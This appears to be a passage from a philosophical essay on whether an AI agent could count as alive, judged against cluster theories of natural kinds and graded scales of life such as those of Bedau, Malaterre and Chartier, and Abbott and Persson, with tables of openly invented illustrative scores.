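An argument like this fails if it overlooks an option, and there seem to be at least two more. One is a cluster without a mechanism. The other is a functional kind, which scientists identify by what its members do, whatever their structure. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's account neglects many of the kinds scientists use, including functional kinds. If life were a functional kind, the functional reading might be the right way to score an AI agent. But it is hard to name a function that all living things share.

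### Stable clusters without a mechanism

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argued that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a cluster useful. To show that it is not sufficient, he used the thermostat in his guest room, which is clearly a homeostatic mechanism. If the wiring is faulty, the temperature will still vary, and his guests care about whether the room stays warm.

Slater used fruit flies to argue that a cluster does not need a mechanism to hold its properties together. Two species of *Drosophila* look almost identical but do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot explain why they share so many properties. They share an ancestor, and nothing has since made them very different. Slater thought "homeostasis" was the wrong word for this, because no mechanism is pulling the two species back together.

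Slater also raises a problem, taken from the philosopher Carl Craver, about what counts as the same mechanism. The processes that maintain one person's liver cells are separate from those that maintain another's, so the cells can belong to one kind only if the processes are of the same type. But a type of process is itself a kind, and if another mechanism has to define that kind, the explanation never ends.

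Slater therefore kept the cluster and replaced the mechanism with stability. He compared a stable cluster to five friends who form a clique. If you see three of them at the shopping mall, the other two are probably there as well. Roughly, his condition is that

P(Φ | φᵢ) is high for many different φᵢ

Here Φ is the whole cluster, φᵢ is a group of some of its properties, and P(Φ | φᵢ) is the probability that something with that group has the cluster. To have the cluster, a thing needs many of its properties, but not necessarily all. The condition doesn't require an individual to keep the properties for long, so an individual could soon lose them all without making the cluster less stable.

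The pattern also has to be more than a coincidence, which means it would still have held if circumstances had been different, at least in the ways that matter to the science concerned. A doctor, for example, wants to know whether a patient would have survived with earlier treatment, but not what would have happened if humans had evolved differently. Slater therefore accepted that the same cluster could be a natural kind for one science but not for another.

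Onishi and Serpico object that an account without causes can't support some of the inferences scientists make. This seems right for inferences about what happens when we intervene. A surgeon can't predict what will happen to the heart or lungs if the other stops just from knowing that the two nearly always occur together in mammals.

In 2018, María Ferreira Ruiz and Jon Umerez adapted the cluster view to life. They agreed with Slater that Boyd's mechanism requirement was a problem, because living things are so varied that a single set of mechanisms is unlikely to explain them all, and many of their features may be accidents of history. The requirement also makes it impossible to distinguish a group that is not a kind from one whose mechanism we have yet to discover. Astrobiologists would need to make that distinction, since they might find something unfamiliar.

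Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez objected that Slater, like Boyd, had judged kinds mainly by whether they support inferences, even though scientists also use kinds to describe things, decide what a discipline studies and guide research. They therefore proposed three conditions: a family of properties must occur together, the pattern must be stable to a relevant degree, and the kind must play some role in scientific practice.

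They think life meets all three. The concept marks out the subject matter of biology, and it guides people who look for life on other planets or try to make it in a laboratory. It can also support inferences, such as Diéguez's example that a planet with a lot of oxygen in its atmosphere probably has or once had life.

Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez argue that these conditions exclude arbitrary collections, such as the objects in a wardrobe, which share properties but which no science uses as a category. A more serious difficulty than such collections is that their account sets no minimum level of stability and leaves decisions about membership largely to scientists. It may explain how life can be a natural kind without settling whether a particular new thing belongs to that kind.

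The philosopher Carol Cleland thinks we can't define life until we have a proper theory of it, and Edouard Machery, another philosopher, thinks trying to define it is pointless because different sciences need different definitions.

### Kinds as courses through time

Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, argue that cluster accounts usually describe a kind at a single moment, although some kinds are easier to recognise by how their members change. "Homeorhetic" means "flowing in a similar way". On their account, a kind begins at a tipping point, where a system takes a new path. Small disturbances don't usually knock the system off this path, and whatever follows the same path belongs to the same kind.

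One of their examples is the fate of agrarian states. A state whose population approaches the limit of what its land can support may collapse, go through a long period of fighting among its elites, or expand into new territory. Two states could look much the same in a given year but already be on different paths. Cancer is another example, because a cell can look intermediate between healthy and cancerous while already on a course that will be hard to reverse.

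This idea suits living things well, though Serpico and Guala don't offer it as a definition of life or as a replacement for every cluster account. An acorn shares few visible properties with an oak, and a caterpillar doesn't look much like a butterfly. Someone who counted properties on a single day would record these differences as missing items, when they reflect different stages of the same development.

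### What could hold life's properties together?

Accounts that drop the mechanism don't explain why the properties of life occur together. Bedau (1996), in *The Nature of Life*, compares a bare cluster of properties to a medical syndrome, a set of symptoms that occur together for no known reason. Doctors who identify a syndrome look for an underlying cause, and sometimes they find one. de Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, describes a similar view of diseases, in which the faulty process in the body is "super-explanatory" because it accounts for many of a disease's other features. Bedau thinks we should settle for an unexplained cluster of life's properties only after every unified explanation has failed.

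Metabolism is one candidate for explaining why the properties of life occur together. Any physical organism has to take in energy to avoid decaying, so metabolism is connected with growth, repair and activity. But a candle flame also takes in material and keeps its form for a while, yet it has hardly any of the other properties. Metabolism alone does not explain why living things have ancestors or vary so much.

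Bedau's own answer is supple adaptation, in which a system keeps producing new kinds of response to new kinds of challenge. A thermostat adapts to temperature, but rigidly, because it always responds in the same way to the same kind of change. Supple adaptation is more like an arms race between predators and prey, in which each improvement on one side creates a new problem for the other.

The responses also have to serve the adapting thing's own goals, the most basic of which is survival. If a clam's shell cracks, repairing it is an appropriate response, whereas letting the soft body ooze out is not. Water running downhill follows the shape of the land, but it has no goals for this to serve. A thermostat's responses serve only the goals of the people who use it.

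Natural selection does not always produce supple adaptation. If the standard for success is fixed, a population improves for a while and then stops. Bedau says selection remains creative only if the standard keeps changing, which can happen when organisms evolve in response to one another. Other processes, including learning and the inheritance of acquired traits, could also produce supple adaptation.

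He defines life in two tiers. A system that is adapting, such as an evolving population, is alive in the primary sense. An organism is alive in a secondary sense, because the adapting system explains its existence in the right way. This lets him count mules as alive but not cars, though he leaves open which explanations are the right ones.

Bedau argues that if this is correct, we should expect Mayr's hallmarks. Natural selection would produce complex, adaptive organisation in creatures with common ancestors and evolved programs. Random variation and historical accidents would make individuals unique and living processes hard to predict. A branching history of births and deaths would also preserve some early accidents, which could explain why all known life uses the same special molecules and why its features often differ in kind and not just in amount.

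This explanation works better for some hallmarks than for others. Descent, natural selection and evolved programs are close to being parts of the process, so it is not very surprising that an evolutionary theory accounts for them. The explanation of complex organisation is more impressive, because we can observe organisation in an individual without knowing its history. Metabolism is not a separate item for Mayr, but Bedau can include it because a physical system could not keep adapting for long without a supply of energy.

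The theory has some odd results. Bedau accepts that populations of viruses, and perhaps of tiny clay crystals, would count as living if they adapt in this way. So would markets and intellectual traditions. He replies that he is explaining the phenomena of life, not reporting how people use the word, and that chemists also classify some things in unexpected ways. An ecosystem that had permanently stopped adapting would be a more direct problem for him, because its organisms would clearly still be alive. He predicts that apparently stable ecosystems always start adapting again.

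Bedau complains that cluster views don't explain why metabolism and reproduction occur together. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez reject this complaint, arguing that the explanation is a job for biology and too much to ask of a theory of kinds. Their argument is reasonable for classifying rabbits and oaks. But an AI agent has some of life's properties without the usual history, so we need to know why those properties normally occur together before we can tell what their presence in an agent means.

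### Do an agent's properties support one another?

A popular version of Boyd's account describes a natural kind as properties that, in Hilary Kornblith's words, "work to maintain and reinforce each other". Magnus, who quotes this description in *NK≠HPC*, thinks this version differs from Boyd's own. We can test whether an agent's properties do this by imagining that one fails and asking what happens to the rest.

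A rabbit's metabolism and its ability to respond to its surroundings depend on each other. If the rabbit stops responding, it can't find food or escape from foxes. Its metabolism soon fails, and then it can't repair itself. If its metabolism fails first, it stops responding.

For Puck, the dependence mostly runs in one direction. If the power fails, Puck immediately stops responding. But if Puck starts giving useless answers, the power stays on, technicians still replace broken chips, and the weights remain intact.

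Some of Puck's properties support one another. Its memory makes its responses more useful, and its work for the user gives it more to remember. Neither the model nor the harness can work as an agent without the other. Training also produced many of the model's abilities together. So Puck has a small cluster of connected properties involving program, organisation and response, which are also where it gets its best strict scores. Energy, repair and copying are outside that cluster because people supply them.

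Money may link Puck's usefulness to its upkeep. If Puck is useful, its user keeps paying, and OpenAI can pay for electricity and repairs. But this link is very weak for an individual dot, because its failure makes almost no difference to OpenAI's income and its success doesn't get it a better server. The link is stronger for the experimental agents that must pay for their own computing or shut down.

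Boyd did not require the mechanism to be inside the individual. The selection pressures on a rabbit, for example, come from outside it. One could therefore argue that OpenAI is the mechanism, because it reliably combines a model, a memory, a virtual machine and a power supply. If we know that something is a dot, we can predict that it has all four.

On Boyd's account, a kind is defined partly by the mechanisms that keep its properties together. An AI agent's properties occur together because a company assembles them into a service, which is very different from heredity or metabolism. This is a good reason to call AI agents a kind, but a poor reason to call them living things. Similarly, dolphins and sharks both have fins and streamlined bodies, but an explanation of how dolphins breathe doesn't apply to sharks.

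Craver's problem applies here too. If we describe the mechanism more broadly, as any process that keeps successful designs and discards the others, it covers both natural selection and product development, but cars and phones also come from such a process. If we describe it narrowly enough to exclude cars, it is hard to see how it would include Puck.

Supple adaptation is a more promising link between AI and life, since Bedau thinks a computer simulation could create real life. But the experiments on evolving AI don't clearly show supple adaptation. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved on a fixed set of problems, and Bedau expects adaptation to level off under those conditions. Some of Hintze's tiny models evolved to copy themselves perfectly and then stopped changing.

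Commercial AI has no fixed target. Companies respond to one another's models, and customers find new uses for them, which create new demands. The industry might therefore show supple adaptation, and on Bedau's theory it could be alive in the way he thinks a market could be. But the industry includes engineers, customers and investors, and Puck is only one of its products. Like a car, Puck would not be alive just because the industry that makes it was.

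Bedau's condition of supple adaptation concerns the adapting thing's own survival and flourishing. Puck by itself can handle requests that nobody anticipated, which is much more than a thermostat can do, but its successes mainly serve its user. A dot that learned to keep itself running in changing conditions would come closer to meeting the condition.

### Does having some of the properties make the rest likely?

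Slater's test is only whether some of the properties are a reliable sign of the others, no matter who supplies them. Suppose we survey 100 organisms and 100 running programs, some of them AI agents, for four properties: a stored program, flexible responses, repair of their own parts, and reproduction. We judge each individual by what it does itself.

This example uses invented numbers and four properties: a stored program, flexible response, self-repair and self-copying. Of the 100 organisms, 84 have all four, 10 are sterile but have the other three, and 6 are dormant and have only a stored program. All 100 pieces of software have a stored program, 40 respond flexibly, 4 repair themselves, 5 copy themselves, and only one has all four.

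| Properties observed | Organisms with them | Of these, with all four | Software with them | Of these, with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and response | 94 | 84 (89%) | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Program and repair | 94 | 84 (89%) | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Program and reproduction | 84 | 84 (100%) | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Response and repair | 94 | 84 (89%) | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Response and reproduction | 84 | 84 (100%) | 2 | 1 (50%) |
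| Repair and reproduction | 84 | 84 (100%) | 1 | 1 (100%) |

The first row is the most relevant to agents such as Puck, which have a program and respond flexibly. Among organisms with those two properties, 89% have all four, compared with only 2.5% of software. The 100% for software in the last row means very little, because it describes a single piece of software.

Requiring all four properties is stricter than Slater's condition, which allows some to be missing. If three are enough, the figures in the first row become 100% for organisms and 7.5% for software, which is still a very large gap.

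We could also combine the two groups, since Slater's condition applies to anything that has the properties. Of the 134 things that then have a program and flexible responses, 85 (63%) have all four properties, so those two properties become a much weaker sign of the rest. Response and repair together are still a good sign, at 89%. The weaker link between program and response and the other properties may help explain why agents can seem alive. Before computers, almost anything that responded flexibly to its surroundings was an organism, so people had good reason to expect the other properties too.

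*Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* uses information theory, which measures how much one fact reduces our uncertainty about another, to restate Boyd's idea of properties occurring together. In the invented survey, finding a stored program in a piece of software doesn't reduce our uncertainty about its other properties, because all software has one.

A real survey would be harder because a company can start thousands of copies of one agent, and we would have to decide whether to count copies or designs. The result would also depend on which agents we included. If we included only self-copying agents, software would look much more like organisms. Thomas Reydon made a related objection to Boyd's account, arguing that it works only for kinds whose members we have already identified in some other way.

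The frequencies must also be stable. In software, they depend heavily on what engineers decide to build. A company could give all its agents a repair tool next month and remove it a month later, while no similar decision could separate an animal's responses from its metabolism. On Slater's account, the pattern would have to survive such design changes because engineers are interested in them.

Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez's conditions give a similar result, although their third is easier to meet. Researchers in artificial life already use the properties of organisms to decide what to build in software, and Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez think this can be useful even if no program ever has all those properties. They distinguish viruses, which biologists study as part of their own subject, from financial markets, to which people only apply biological methods. AI agents are currently more like the markets.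 Researchers draw family trees of models and test what happens when they remove parts, but usually to understand or improve software.

### Crops, symbionts and a changing cluster

The best argument for including AI begins with the fact that living things also depend on one another. Modern maize relies on people to spread its seeds. The bacterium *Buchnera* lives inside aphid cells and has lost many of the genes it would need to live anywhere else. The aphids also need the nutrients it makes. If outside help disqualified Puck, it would seem to disqualify *Buchnera* and maize as well.

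This shows that dependence is not a good enough reason to exclude AI, but what a living thing does with the help matters. An aphid supplies *Buchnera* with food and shelter, which the bacterium uses to run its own chemistry, build new parts and divide. A farmer plants and waters maize, but each plant makes its own leaves, roots and seeds. In both cases, outside help supports a cluster of properties that are still closely connected in the organism. For Puck, people and machines do most of the jobs from start to finish.

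*Buchnera* also affects its own supply. If the bacteria in an aphid stop making nutrients, the aphid does badly, and so do they. Puck affects its supply only loosely, through OpenAI's income. An agent that had to earn money for its own server would be more like *Buchnera*, even if people still owned the server and generated the electricity.

The case also relies on the idea that clusters can change. On Boyd's account, a kind may gain or lose properties over time, and Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez say that we should revise the cluster in light of new evidence. The first living things may have lacked properties that nearly all organisms now have. Perhaps AI is an early member of a broader kind in which only one branch has metabolism and self-repair.

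However, we can't simply drop those two properties to include AI. Boyd argued that scientists discover what belongs in a cluster. If we counted today's agents as alive, we could no longer expect a living thing to feed itself, heal or have offspring, and we would learn little about agents that we didn't already know from calling them software.

The case would be stronger if most agents paid for their own computing, replaced failing servers and made working copies of themselves. The 2.5% in the table would then rise. Each ability would also help maintain the others, because an agent would need money to get a server, a server to run, and good responses to earn more money. That would be evidence under both Boyd's test and Slater's, although such an agent would still not turn electricity into parts of itself.

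Serpico and Guala suggest also looking at whether agents have reached a tipping point and started on a course that is hard to reverse. An oak can't become an acorn again, but OpenAI could presumably restore an old copy of Puck's memory and files, and Puck would carry on as though the intervening weeks had not happened. Agents that had spread across many machines, and that nobody could easily recall or reset, would have a course of their own in a way that Puck does not.

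## Attempts to measure how alive something is

Cluster views allow for borderline cases but don't rank them. A virus and a prion (a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold) both lack some of life's usual properties, but we can't tell from a cluster view alone which is closer to being alive. The Life* Score was an attempt to answer this kind of question for AI. Chemists, biologists and philosophers have tried to answer it for things between molecules and cells.

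### Scales with fixed ends

In ordinary logic, a thing is either alive or not. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, lets a thing belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1. Bruylants, Bartik and Reisse proposed in *Is it Useful to Have a Clear-cut Definition of Life?* (2010) that "living system" is such a category. They reasoned that if lifeless chemistry turned into cells gradually, some systems along the way must have been partly alive.

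The scale runs from 0 to 1. Anything that biologists class as a bacterium, an archaeon or a eukaryote (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) scores 1, so a cat, a sequoia and a bacterium are equal. To score above 0, a system must consist of organic molecules and liquid water, its molecules must interact, and the whole must have properties that the separate parts lack. A virus falls in between. So would a bubble of fatty molecules containing self-copying RNA, which would probably score higher than the bubble or the RNA alone.

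Fuzzy logic normally requires a membership function, a rule that gives each thing its number. The three chemists did not provide one. They thought scientists would first have to agree on criteria, and expected membrane researchers and RNA researchers to choose different ones. In *Prebiotic chemistry* (2011), they called the number a "life index", but still thought partly living systems could only be ranked, not given absolute values. The index can also change with new discoveries. Amino acids could once have scored above 0, but dropped to 0 because scientists found them in meteorites, where no life had made them.

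The choice of function can change the result greatly. If we used the share of a list's points that Puck meets, its strict score would range from 0.29 to 0.5, depending on the list. By the chemists' own criteria it would be 0, because Puck is not made of organic molecules and water.

Bruylants and colleagues wrote that a robot is not a living system in the biological sense. They accepted that roboticists might want their own scale, but thought nothing could be learned from putting a robot and a bubble of fatty molecules on the same one. That may be true in origin-of-life chemistry, but a biocentrist wants to know whether a robot belongs in the same category as a beetle, and can't find out from separate scales.

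*Beyond categorical definitions of life* (Malaterre and Chartier, 2019) describes a scale with definite steps that Bedau proposed in 2011. He designed it for protocells, simple cell-like systems that chemists try to build. A complete protocell has a container, a metabolism and a program. Its place on the scale depends on how many of nine possible interactions it has. In six of them, one of these functions affects another, and in the other three, a function regulates itself.

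On the strict reading, Puck has only a program, so it would be at or near the bottom. It would be a few steps higher on the functional reading, because electricity keeps the program and the sandbox running, and the sandbox protects some of the agent's files. Neither the program nor the sandbox does much to support the power supply.

Malaterre and Chartier objected that this scale treats each function as either present or absent. A leaky bubble and a bacterial membrane would both count as containers, although the membrane is a far better one. They wanted to measure how well a thing performs each function.

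### How 30,000 articles became eight dimensions

*Lifeness signatures and the roots of the tree of life* (Malaterre, 2010) had already argued that living systems differ from nonliving matter by degree, along several dimensions. To identify these dimensions without relying on their own intuitions, Malaterre and Chartier collected 30,622 biology articles from 54 journals, about three-quarters of them published between 2007 and 2012. After they removed reference lists, figures, tables, and very common and very rare words, they had 943,508 paragraphs containing 12,671 different terms.

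A program then used mutual information to measure how strongly each pair of words was associated. Mutual information is how much knowing whether one word appears in a paragraph reduces uncertainty about whether the other does. Suppose two words each appear in 100 of 1,000 paragraphs. By chance, they would share about 10 paragraphs, and their mutual information would be zero. If they shared 50, it would be about 0.09 bits.

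Each word now had a list of 12,671 numbers, one for its association with each term. The closeness of two words with lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if the words have almost no associations in common. Two words can therefore be close even if they don't often appear together, as long as they tend to appear with the same other words.

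The next step was topic modelling, which looks for groups of related words. The program placed 200 centres among the words and moved them repeatedly until each was in the middle of a group. Malaterre and Chartier chose 200 by trial and error, because fewer groups mixed unrelated subjects and more groups repeated one another. To name each topic, they read the 50 words closest to its centre and some sample passages. They then sorted the topics by hand into 11 categories.

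They set aside three categories, on applications, experiments and research methods, which contained 85 of the 200 topics. The other eight categories became the dimensions of "lifeness", their word for how alive something is. Two concern metabolism and the proteins that drive it, and three concern cell structure, genetics and the ability to evolve. The last three concern interactions with the surroundings, with plants and animals, and with humans.

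### Where bacteria, viruses and prions came out

Malaterre and Chartier measured how close the words for seven things were to each dimension, grouping related words such as "phage" and "bacteriophage". They divided each result by the result for bacteria on the same dimension, so bacteria always score 1.

| Thing | What it is | Scores on the eight dimensions | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Single-celled organisms | 1 on all of them | 1 |
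| Archaea | Single-celled organisms on a separate branch of the tree of life | Similar pattern to bacteria, but mostly lower | About halfway |
| Viruses | Packets of genes that need a host cell | Above bacteria for plants and animals and for humans; fairly high for genetics and structure; low for metabolism | About halfway |
| Plasmids | Small rings of DNA, mostly found in bacteria | Weak overall, strongest for genetics | Lower |
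| Phages | Viruses that infect bacteria | Weak overall, strongest for genetics and surroundings | Lower |
| Prions | Misfolded proteins that spread | Low except for proteins, plants and animals, and humans | Lower |
| Adenine | A small molecule found in DNA | Lowest or nearly lowest on all of them | 0 |

To get the overall value, they treated the eight scores as a position in eight-dimensional space and measured the straight-line distance from bacteria. If eᵢ is a thing's score on dimension i, this distance is

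d = √(Σ(1 − eᵢ)²)

They then rescaled the distances so that bacteria had a value of 1 and adenine 0, which amounts to subtracting d/d(adenine) from 1.

Many biologists would expect viruses to rank below bacteria, but it is surprising that archaea rank level with viruses. Archaea feed, grow and divide by themselves, and nobody doubts that they are alive. Malaterre and Chartier suggest that biologists may have studied archaea less, or that archaea may be simpler than bacteria in many respects. Neither explanation seems to justify the ranking.

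The formula also treats a score above 1 as a shortfall. If adenine scored 0.2 on every dimension, something that scored 0.5 on all eight would have an overall value of about 0.38, and so would something that scored 1.5 on all eight. The high scores of viruses for interactions with humans, plants and animals therefore lower their overall value. Malaterre and Chartier thought that organisms more complex than bacteria could have a higher overall value, but bacteria have the highest value possible because the formula in effect measures resemblance to them.

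Malaterre (2024), in *Is Life Binary or Gradual?*, suggests averaging the scores instead, which would avoid this problem.

### Do the articles measure life?

Malaterre and Chartier argue that biologists as a group know more about these things than any individual scientist or philosopher. They also assume that the more sophisticated a property is, the more research it attracts, so a thing's closeness to a property indicates how well it performs on that property. The results held up when they changed the number of topics and the measure of association. Malaterre still defends the approach and says that how alive something is remains an objective fact, whatever the purpose of the research.

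However, a word can be close to a topic for many reasons. Malaterre and Chartier acknowledge that adenine gets some credit for metabolism because it takes part in metabolism, though it has no metabolism of its own. Similarly, a paragraph explaining that viruses have no metabolism strengthens the association between "virus" and "metabolism". "Antibiotic" probably appears near many of the same words as "bacteria", but antibiotics aren't alive. Adenine was the only clearly nonliving thing in the study, so we can't tell from the results how often nonliving things would get credit this way.

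The scores for phages are further evidence that research interests affect the results. Phages are viruses and need a host cell like other viruses, but they scored lower than viruses in general. This is probably because they infect bacteria rather than people, crops or livestock, so they appear less often in articles about disease. The topics in the human dimension include teeth, tumours and transplants.

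Malaterre and Chartier reply that interactions are a real part of what these things do. Infection is something a virus does, but the number of articles about it depends partly on who gets infected. If a virus spread from bats to people, its score would probably rise, but it would not become more alive. The study therefore mainly measures how biologists write, which is only indirect evidence of what the things they write about can do.

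### Scoring by family resemblance

Abbott and Persson scored the things themselves, using a method drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Board games, ball games and card games are connected by overlapping similarities, much as some members of a family have the same nose and others the same laugh, but they do not seem to share any one feature that sets them apart from everything else. Solitaire has no opponent, but we recognise it as a game because it is enough like other card games.

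Family resemblance differs from Boyd's account because it does not require a mechanism that explains the similarities. Abbott and Persson take no position on whether life is a natural kind.

Their list has 33 criteria. Some are broad, such as order and adaptation to the environment, and others are narrow, such as chromosomes and protoplasm (the living contents of a cell). They scored 32 things. Seventeen are organisms, from the gut bacterium *E. coli* to humans, and eight are usually considered nonliving, such as snowflakes, clay crystals and prions. The other seven are doubtful cases: four viruses or virus-like agents, sperm, red blood cells, and plastids (the parts of plant cells that include chloroplasts).

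Each thing got a 1 or a 0 on each criterion. Some scores were hard to decide. A red blood cell, for example, develops under the control of genes but contains none once it is mature. An earlier version of the paper presented the method as a way to describe our intuitions about life, whereas the published version emphasises that it uses the actual properties of things. Both descriptions are partly right, because the properties are real but people have to decide what counts as having them.

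A program then grouped similar things together, much as in the *What Lives?* study. It did not use any information about which things are alive. It produced two main groups:

| Group | Usually considered living | Doubtful | Usually considered nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (20 things) | All 17 organisms | Sperm, red blood cells, plastids | None |
| Second (12 things) | None | DNA virus, RNA virus, virophage, viroid | All eight |

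A virophage is a virus that preys on other viruses, and a viroid is a small infectious piece of RNA.

Abbott and Persson suggest that the program grouped sperm and red blood cells with the organisms because they met slightly more criteria than viruses did. That can't be the whole explanation, because the program compared which criteria each thing met, not only how many. Sperm and red blood cells are cells, so they probably share more criteria with the parasitic bacteria that the program placed near them.

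In a second analysis, Abbott and Persson looked for combinations of criteria that accounted for most of the differences. The strongest combination accounted for 55% of the variation and rose with every criterion, so it was close to a simple count of criteria met. The next accounted for 14% and may contrast reproduction and evolution with metabolism and homeostasis.

They also tested whether the criteria could predict which of 32 things people call living. When they labelled all the doubtful cases living, the predictions were right for only 14 things, while calling everything alive would have been right for 24. When they labelled the doubtful cases nonliving instead, the predictions were all right. They take the first result as a sign that more information doesn't necessarily help, but 32 things may be too few for an analysis with so many criteria.

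Abbott's 40 biologists, who were at every stage of their careers, split almost evenly over whether viruses are alive. This suggests that neither answer can be taken for granted, although most introductory textbooks state that viruses are not alive. Even if the 40 had been a random sample of all biologists, the true share who consider viruses alive could be from about 35% to 65%.

### Adding an AI agent

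The articles Malaterre and Chartier analyzed end in 2012, long before agents like Puck existed. Their topic on computers belongs to the methods category, which they set aside. Their method also can't score a word that appears in fewer than about 100 paragraphs, which is why they could not score protocells.

Running the same analysis on current articles would create a different problem. Biologists use AI to predict protein shapes and to analyse genes and medical scans. The analysis could place "AI" close to proteins, genetics and humans because it is a popular tool, just as it might place "microscope" there.

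The method would need articles in which researchers study agents, and a way to record who performs each action. A language model could read each passage and note, for example, whether an agent or a technician repaired a server. The study would also need to include tools such as microscopes and spreadsheets, to check that they don't score as highly as organisms.

Malaterre's later essay also describes a more direct approach, which compares how well things perform one function at a time. For example, a fixed pore in a mineral ranks lowest at staying separate from the surroundings, followed by fragile bubbles of fatty acids, then sturdier ones, and finally membranes with specialised transporters.

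Puck's sandbox is hard to place on this scale because it can be as selective as an advanced membrane, but Puck did not build it, just as molecules in a mineral pore did not build the pore. We would have to score how well a boundary works separately from who makes it, which is roughly the difference between the functional and strict readings.

Memes, ideas that spread from person to person, were the nearest thing to software in Abbott and Persson's study, and they fell into the second group. The researchers suggest adding hypothetical forms of life and say the analysis could include advances in AI as they happen.

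If they added Puck without changing anything else, it would probably join the second group too. Twelve of the 33 criteria concern biological materials or chemistry, so Puck would lose more than a third of the points whatever it could do. The twelve include DNA, genes, chromosomes and nucleic acids, so having no DNA would count against Puck four times.

Removing the chemical criteria would make the list fairer to software but worse at identifying life. When Abbott and Persson labelled the doubtful cases living, chromosomes and genes were among the best predictors. Order, adaptation and reproduction by any means could apply to software, but they were among the worst predictors under both ways of labelling those cases.

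An agent would also meet some criteria but not others that always went with them in the study. Everything with a metabolism also grew and responded to stimuli, so Abbott and Persson merged these three criteria for some of the analyses. Puck responds to stimuli but doesn't grow or have a metabolism of its own, so neither 1 nor 0 would be the right score for the merged criterion.

The three would have to be scored separately, and the study would need more things that respond without growing, such as thermostats, laptops and robots. If Puck were the only software on the list, it might be grouped with memes or viruses just because nothing more similar was available. Including the others could show whether agents group with laptops, with viruses or by themselves.

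## Whether a cluster view makes life a matter of degree

Anyone who tries to measure how alive something is assumes that life comes in degrees. A cluster view seems to support this, since a thing can have more or fewer of the properties in the cluster. But "life comes in degrees" can mean three different things, and a cluster view supports some of them better than others.

Calling life a matter of degree can mean that its boundary is vague, so that some things are neither definitely alive nor definitely not. It can also mean that some things are more alive than others, or that things differ along several dimensions, such as metabolism and reproduction, with no common scale that combines them.

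### Vagueness, degree and dimension

A category can be vague without having degrees. A tree stump beside a picnic table may be a borderline chair, but an armchair isn't more of a chair than a kitchen chair. A property can also have degrees without being vague. Water can be warmer or cooler, but "above 50°C" has an exact boundary.

A marathon runner has more endurance than a weightlifter but less strength, so we can't say which of them is more athletic until we decide how much endurance and strength count. Decathlon officials handle this problem with tables that convert times and distances into points, and different tables could produce a different winner.

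A cluster view makes the boundary of life vague because it requires no single property and doesn't fix how many are enough. A mule has nearly all the properties and is clearly alive, and a crystal has too few to be alive, but something with about half of them may have no definite status. Requiring five properties out of eight would remove the vagueness, but a cluster view gives no reason to choose five rather than four.

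A cluster view also fits the idea that life has several dimensions, since each property can be one. It doesn't specify how to combine them into a single degree of life, but we can still rank some things without deciding how much each property counts. If one thing does at least as well as another on every property, and better on at least one, it ranks higher. A bacterium ranks above a crystal in this way.

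Such comparisons become rarer as the number of properties grows. Suppose that scores on different properties were unrelated and that no two things ever tied. The chance that one of two things beat the other on all *n* properties would be

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If two things were equally likely to score higher on each property, independently of the others, the chance that one of them would score higher on every property would be 1 in 8 for four properties and 1 in 128 for eight. In nature, living things tend to have many of the properties together, so most familiar comparisons are easy. For example, a bacterium has nearly all of them and a crystal has almost none. Viruses and AI agents are harder to compare because each has a different part of the cluster.

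### A ranking that depends on the weights

The scores in this table are invented, but they roughly reflect what viruses and AI agents can do.

| | Stored program | Flexible response | Building its own parts | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| AI agent | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The virus scores higher on three of the four properties and the agent on one, so to rank them we have to give each property a weight.

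Someone who studies the origin of life might give reproduction the most weight, because evolution can't begin until something makes copies of itself. Someone more interested in how organisms cope with changing surroundings might give response the most weight. Both weightings are reasonable, and the next table shows the results of each.

| Most important property | Weight of program | Weight of response | Weight of building | Weight of reproduction | Virus | AI agent |
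|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Response | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The two weightings rank the virus and the agent in opposite orders, although the facts about both stay the same. If response has a weight of *w* and reproduction has the remaining 0.6 − *w*, the virus scores 0.70 − 0.7*w* and the agent scores 0.22 + 0.8*w*. The agent therefore scores higher when *w* is above 0.32. If we instead judged each by its weakest property, they would tie at 0.1.

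One could object that the weights are facts for scientists to discover, as Boyd thought. For example, we could give more weight to properties that are better signs of the rest of the cluster. But a good sign of life need not contribute much to being alive. DNA is an excellent sign that something is or was alive, yet a dead branch still contains it. The weights would also depend on which things we surveyed, since a stored program is a good sign of the other properties among familiar natural objects but not among software.

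Researchers who rank things have had to add their own rule, and they disagree about what it should be. Bedau (2012) argues that the simplest chemical life consists of a container, a metabolism and a program that form an integrated whole. His account includes a nine-step scale that counts interactions between the three.

Malaterre and Chartier think that what a thing does, and how well, matters more than how its functions interact. They compare this to a motorbike with a sidecar. The sidecar has to be attached, but the passenger seat distinguishes the vehicle from an ordinary motorbike.

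Malaterre and Chartier's own ranking of viruses below bacteria also depends on a rule for combining scores. Viruses scored higher than bacteria on two of the eight dimensions, so bacteria rank higher overall only after the scores are combined, with each dimension given equal weight.

### Arguments for a continuum

Farmer and Belin preferred to think of life as a continuum, with some patterns "more or less alive than others". Their best argument is that intermediate cases exist. They saw viruses as in many respects midway between living and nonliving systems, and noted that some models of life's origin include "proto-organisms" that would have been partly alive. If life were an either/or property, we would have to classify each of these as either alive or not alive.

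But being midway in many respects doesn't make something half alive. A virus has genes but no metabolism of its own, so it is high on one dimension and low on another, and an overall score would depend on how each is weighted. Farmer and Belin's comparison of computer viruses with biological ones is safer because it doesn't require weights. They thought computer viruses were less fully alive because they were less stable and needed people in order to evolve, and they didn't mention anything that computer viruses did better.

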